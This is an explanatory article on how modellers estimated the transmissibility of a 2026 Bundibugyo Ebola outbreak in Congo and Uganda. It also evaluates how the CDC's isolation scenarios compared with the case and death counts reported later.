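The travel method depends heavily on why and how people travel. Kim, Mills and Donnelly adapted it to local conditions in *Cross-border travel patterns affect magnitude estimates for the Ebola Bundibugyo epidemic*. Border data showed that 64.7 per cent of trips from the two main affected provinces to Uganda lasted less than a day, according to Oxford Martin School's *Estimating the size of an Ebola outbreak*. Many infected visitors would therefore have gone home before anyone could detect them, so the usual method underestimates the total. But some patients had gone to Uganda specifically for treatment, and if sick people are more likely to travel, the usual method overestimates it.

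### Estimates of the reproduction number

Modellers had very little information on how fast Bundibugyo virus spreads. The table lists estimates from its two earlier outbreaks and from 2026. ECDC's overview gives the 2012 and Epiforecasts estimates, and *Estimated Transmissibility and Case Fatality Rate of Bundibugyo Virus, Uganda, 2007* (de Padua and Akhmetzhanov, 2026) gives the one for 2007. *Modeled Scenario Projections for the Ebola Disease Outbreak Caused by Bundibugyo Virus* (Mooring, Koval and colleagues, 2026) gives the CDC's value. The last estimate is from an unsigned online notebook, *Ebola DRC & Uganda 2026*.

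| Source | Data | Reproduction number | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| de Padua and Akhmetzhanov | Uganda, 2007, before control | 1.55 | – |
| Study cited by ECDC | Congo, 2012 | 1.37 | 0.85–2.02 (95%) |
| Mooring and colleagues | 2026, deaths to 24 May | 2.51 | 2.27–2.82 (middle half) |
| Epiforecasts | 2026, to 13 June | – | 1.29–3.06 (90%) |
| *Ebola DRC & Uganda 2026* | 2026, early growth | 5.45 | 4.32–6.58 (95%) |

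The CDC's R0 estimate of 2.51 is effectively an assumption. Mooring and colleagues began with a distribution of R0 values centred on 2.5, based on earlier Ebola outbreaks, and report that fitting the model hardly changed it. They fitted the model only to the total deaths by 24 May and left the starting date open. A lower R0 with an earlier start could produce the same total, so the data could not determine R0.

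The CDC also had to rely on data from other species of the virus for the time between infections. Its list of inputs, *Model parameters and assumptions for branching process model of Ebola disease outbreak*, shows that the modellers used Nash and colleagues' pooled serial interval and let the mean generation interval vary from about 13.3 to 17.4 days for a typical latent period. The serial interval in the notebook was 12 days.

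The notebook's R0 is high mainly because its growth rate of 0.168 a day implies that cases doubled every four days. McCabe and colleagues considered doubling times of 7 to 14 days plausible, a range based loosely on early genetic analyses. With the WHO team's West African serial interval, that range gives an R0 between 1.95 and 3.33.

Testing expanded rapidly in the first weeks and included older suspected cases, so confirmed cases were a poor guide to the outbreak's growth. Between 2 and 13 June, the confirmed total grew at 0.070 a day, which gives a reproduction number of 2.46 with the WHO interval. Over the next 11 days it grew at 0.022 a day, which gives 1.38. Transmission is unlikely to have changed that much so quickly.

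Epiforecasts used several kinds of data and allowed for incomplete reporting, so its range is the most credible of the 2026 results. But the range is too wide to be much use for planning, because to control the outbreak responders would have to prevent 22 per cent of transmission at the lower end and 67 per cent at the upper end.

### The CDC's scenarios and the outcome

On 5 June, Mooring and colleagues published projections for 22 August, 90 days after the assumed start of control measures. Their model simulated random chains of infection. In each scenario, a fixed share of patients entered isolation an average of two days after their first symptoms and infected nobody afterwards.

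Official figures for 24 May listed 10 confirmed and 223 suspected deaths, so the researchers ran the model assuming true totals of 50, 100 and 200 deaths. The table shows the share of simulations that reached each threshold, assuming 50 deaths.

| Patients isolated | 20,000 or more cases | 4,000 or more deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 65% | 69% |
| 50% | 17% | 22% |
| 70% | 1% | 3% |

When 20 per cent of patients were isolated, 85 per cent of simulations reached 10,000 cases, compared with 6 per cent when 70 per cent were isolated. Higher starting totals made large outbreaks more likely. If there had already been 200 deaths, 42 per cent of simulations reached 10,000 cases even with 70 per cent of patients isolated.

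Congo had 5,794 confirmed cases on 26 August, according to WHO. Linear interpolation between the figures for 15 and 26 August gives about 5,500 cases and 2,600 deaths on 22 August. By 7 September WHO's total was still only 6,757, about a third of 20,000. Judged by confirmed cases alone, the scenario with 70 per cent isolation came closest.

But in August, Yap Boum of the Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention (Africa CDC) said that health workers were detecting only 30 to 40 per cent of cases, according to Cullinan (2026), in *Ebola Outbreak May Be Three Times The Official Size*. On that basis, the true total on 22 August was about 13,700 to 18,300. In the 70 per cent scenario, only 5 per cent of simulations ended between 10,000 and 20,000 cases, so the scenario with 50 per cent isolation probably came closest.

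The number of deaths is also evidence against the 70 per cent scenario. Ninety per cent of its simulations had fewer than 2,000 deaths, but Congo had reported about 2,600. Part of the difference arises because the model assumed that about 33 per cent of patients die, while 48 per cent of confirmed patients had died by late August. The death rate among all infected people is probably lower than 48 per cent, because mild cases are easier to miss.

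The actual isolation rate was almost certainly below 50 per cent, since responders can't isolate patients they haven't found. The CDC's incident manager, Satish Pillai, said in June that isolation seemed to be at the lower end of the modelled range, according to ABC News' *Ebola outbreak could exceed 20,000 cases in 3 months* (2026). The 20 per cent scenario may therefore have matched the response best, although it usually produced more cases than even the corrected count.

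The CDC's model was not clearly wrong, because 35 per cent of its simulations also stayed below 20,000 cases. But the outcome suggests that the assumed R0 was too high, that people became more careful, or both. ECDC had warned on 17 June that the model used a high R0 for this virus and left out changes in behaviour.

### Faults of 2014 that recurred

The 2026 models handled uncertainty much better than most early models of the West African epidemic. The CDC used a stochastic model and varied R0, the generation interval, the fatality rate and the amount of superspreading. It gave the probability of each outcome and limited its projections to three months, as Meltzer and colleagues had suggested. None of the main groups published an R0 with an interval as narrow as Althaus's.

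However, modellers again had to borrow important values from other outbreaks, mostly of a different virus. Better contact tracing would help replace these with values from the current outbreak, but in August health workers were tracing only about 16 per cent of patients' contacts, according to Africa CDC. ESCMID's *Day-100 update Bundibugyo virus disease outbreak* (2026) reports that many cases had arisen outside known transmission chains. Researchers can't measure the serial interval reliably without knowing who infected whom.

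The CDC's scenarios also assumed that transmission stays constant once control measures begin. *Rapid Geographic Expansion, Decelerating Growth, and Six-Month Scenario Projections* (Mwenebitu, Areda and colleagues, 2026) later analysed the first 61 Congolese situation reports and found that growth was slowing as the virus reached new areas. Growth had slowed in many West African districts too. On 2 December, the French research agency ANRS MIE announced a new modelling study of the outbreak in *Ebola : une nouvelle modélisation de l’épidémie* (2026). The study aims to help control the virus's spread.

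News coverage again focused on the highest scenario. ABC News said in its headline that 20,000 cases could occur "without urgent public health measures". Readers could easily take this as a forecast, although the CDC had also published scenarios in which so many cases were unlikely.

Scenarios of this kind are difficult to score even afterwards. A proper test of the 20 per cent scenario would require knowing what share of patients responders isolated, and how soon. The available detection figures give only a rough upper limit on that share, so an error in the projection could come from either a wrong R0 or a wrong assumption about isolation. Weekly forecasts that don't depend on such an assumption, like those Funk and colleagues evaluated, are much easier to check against later counts.
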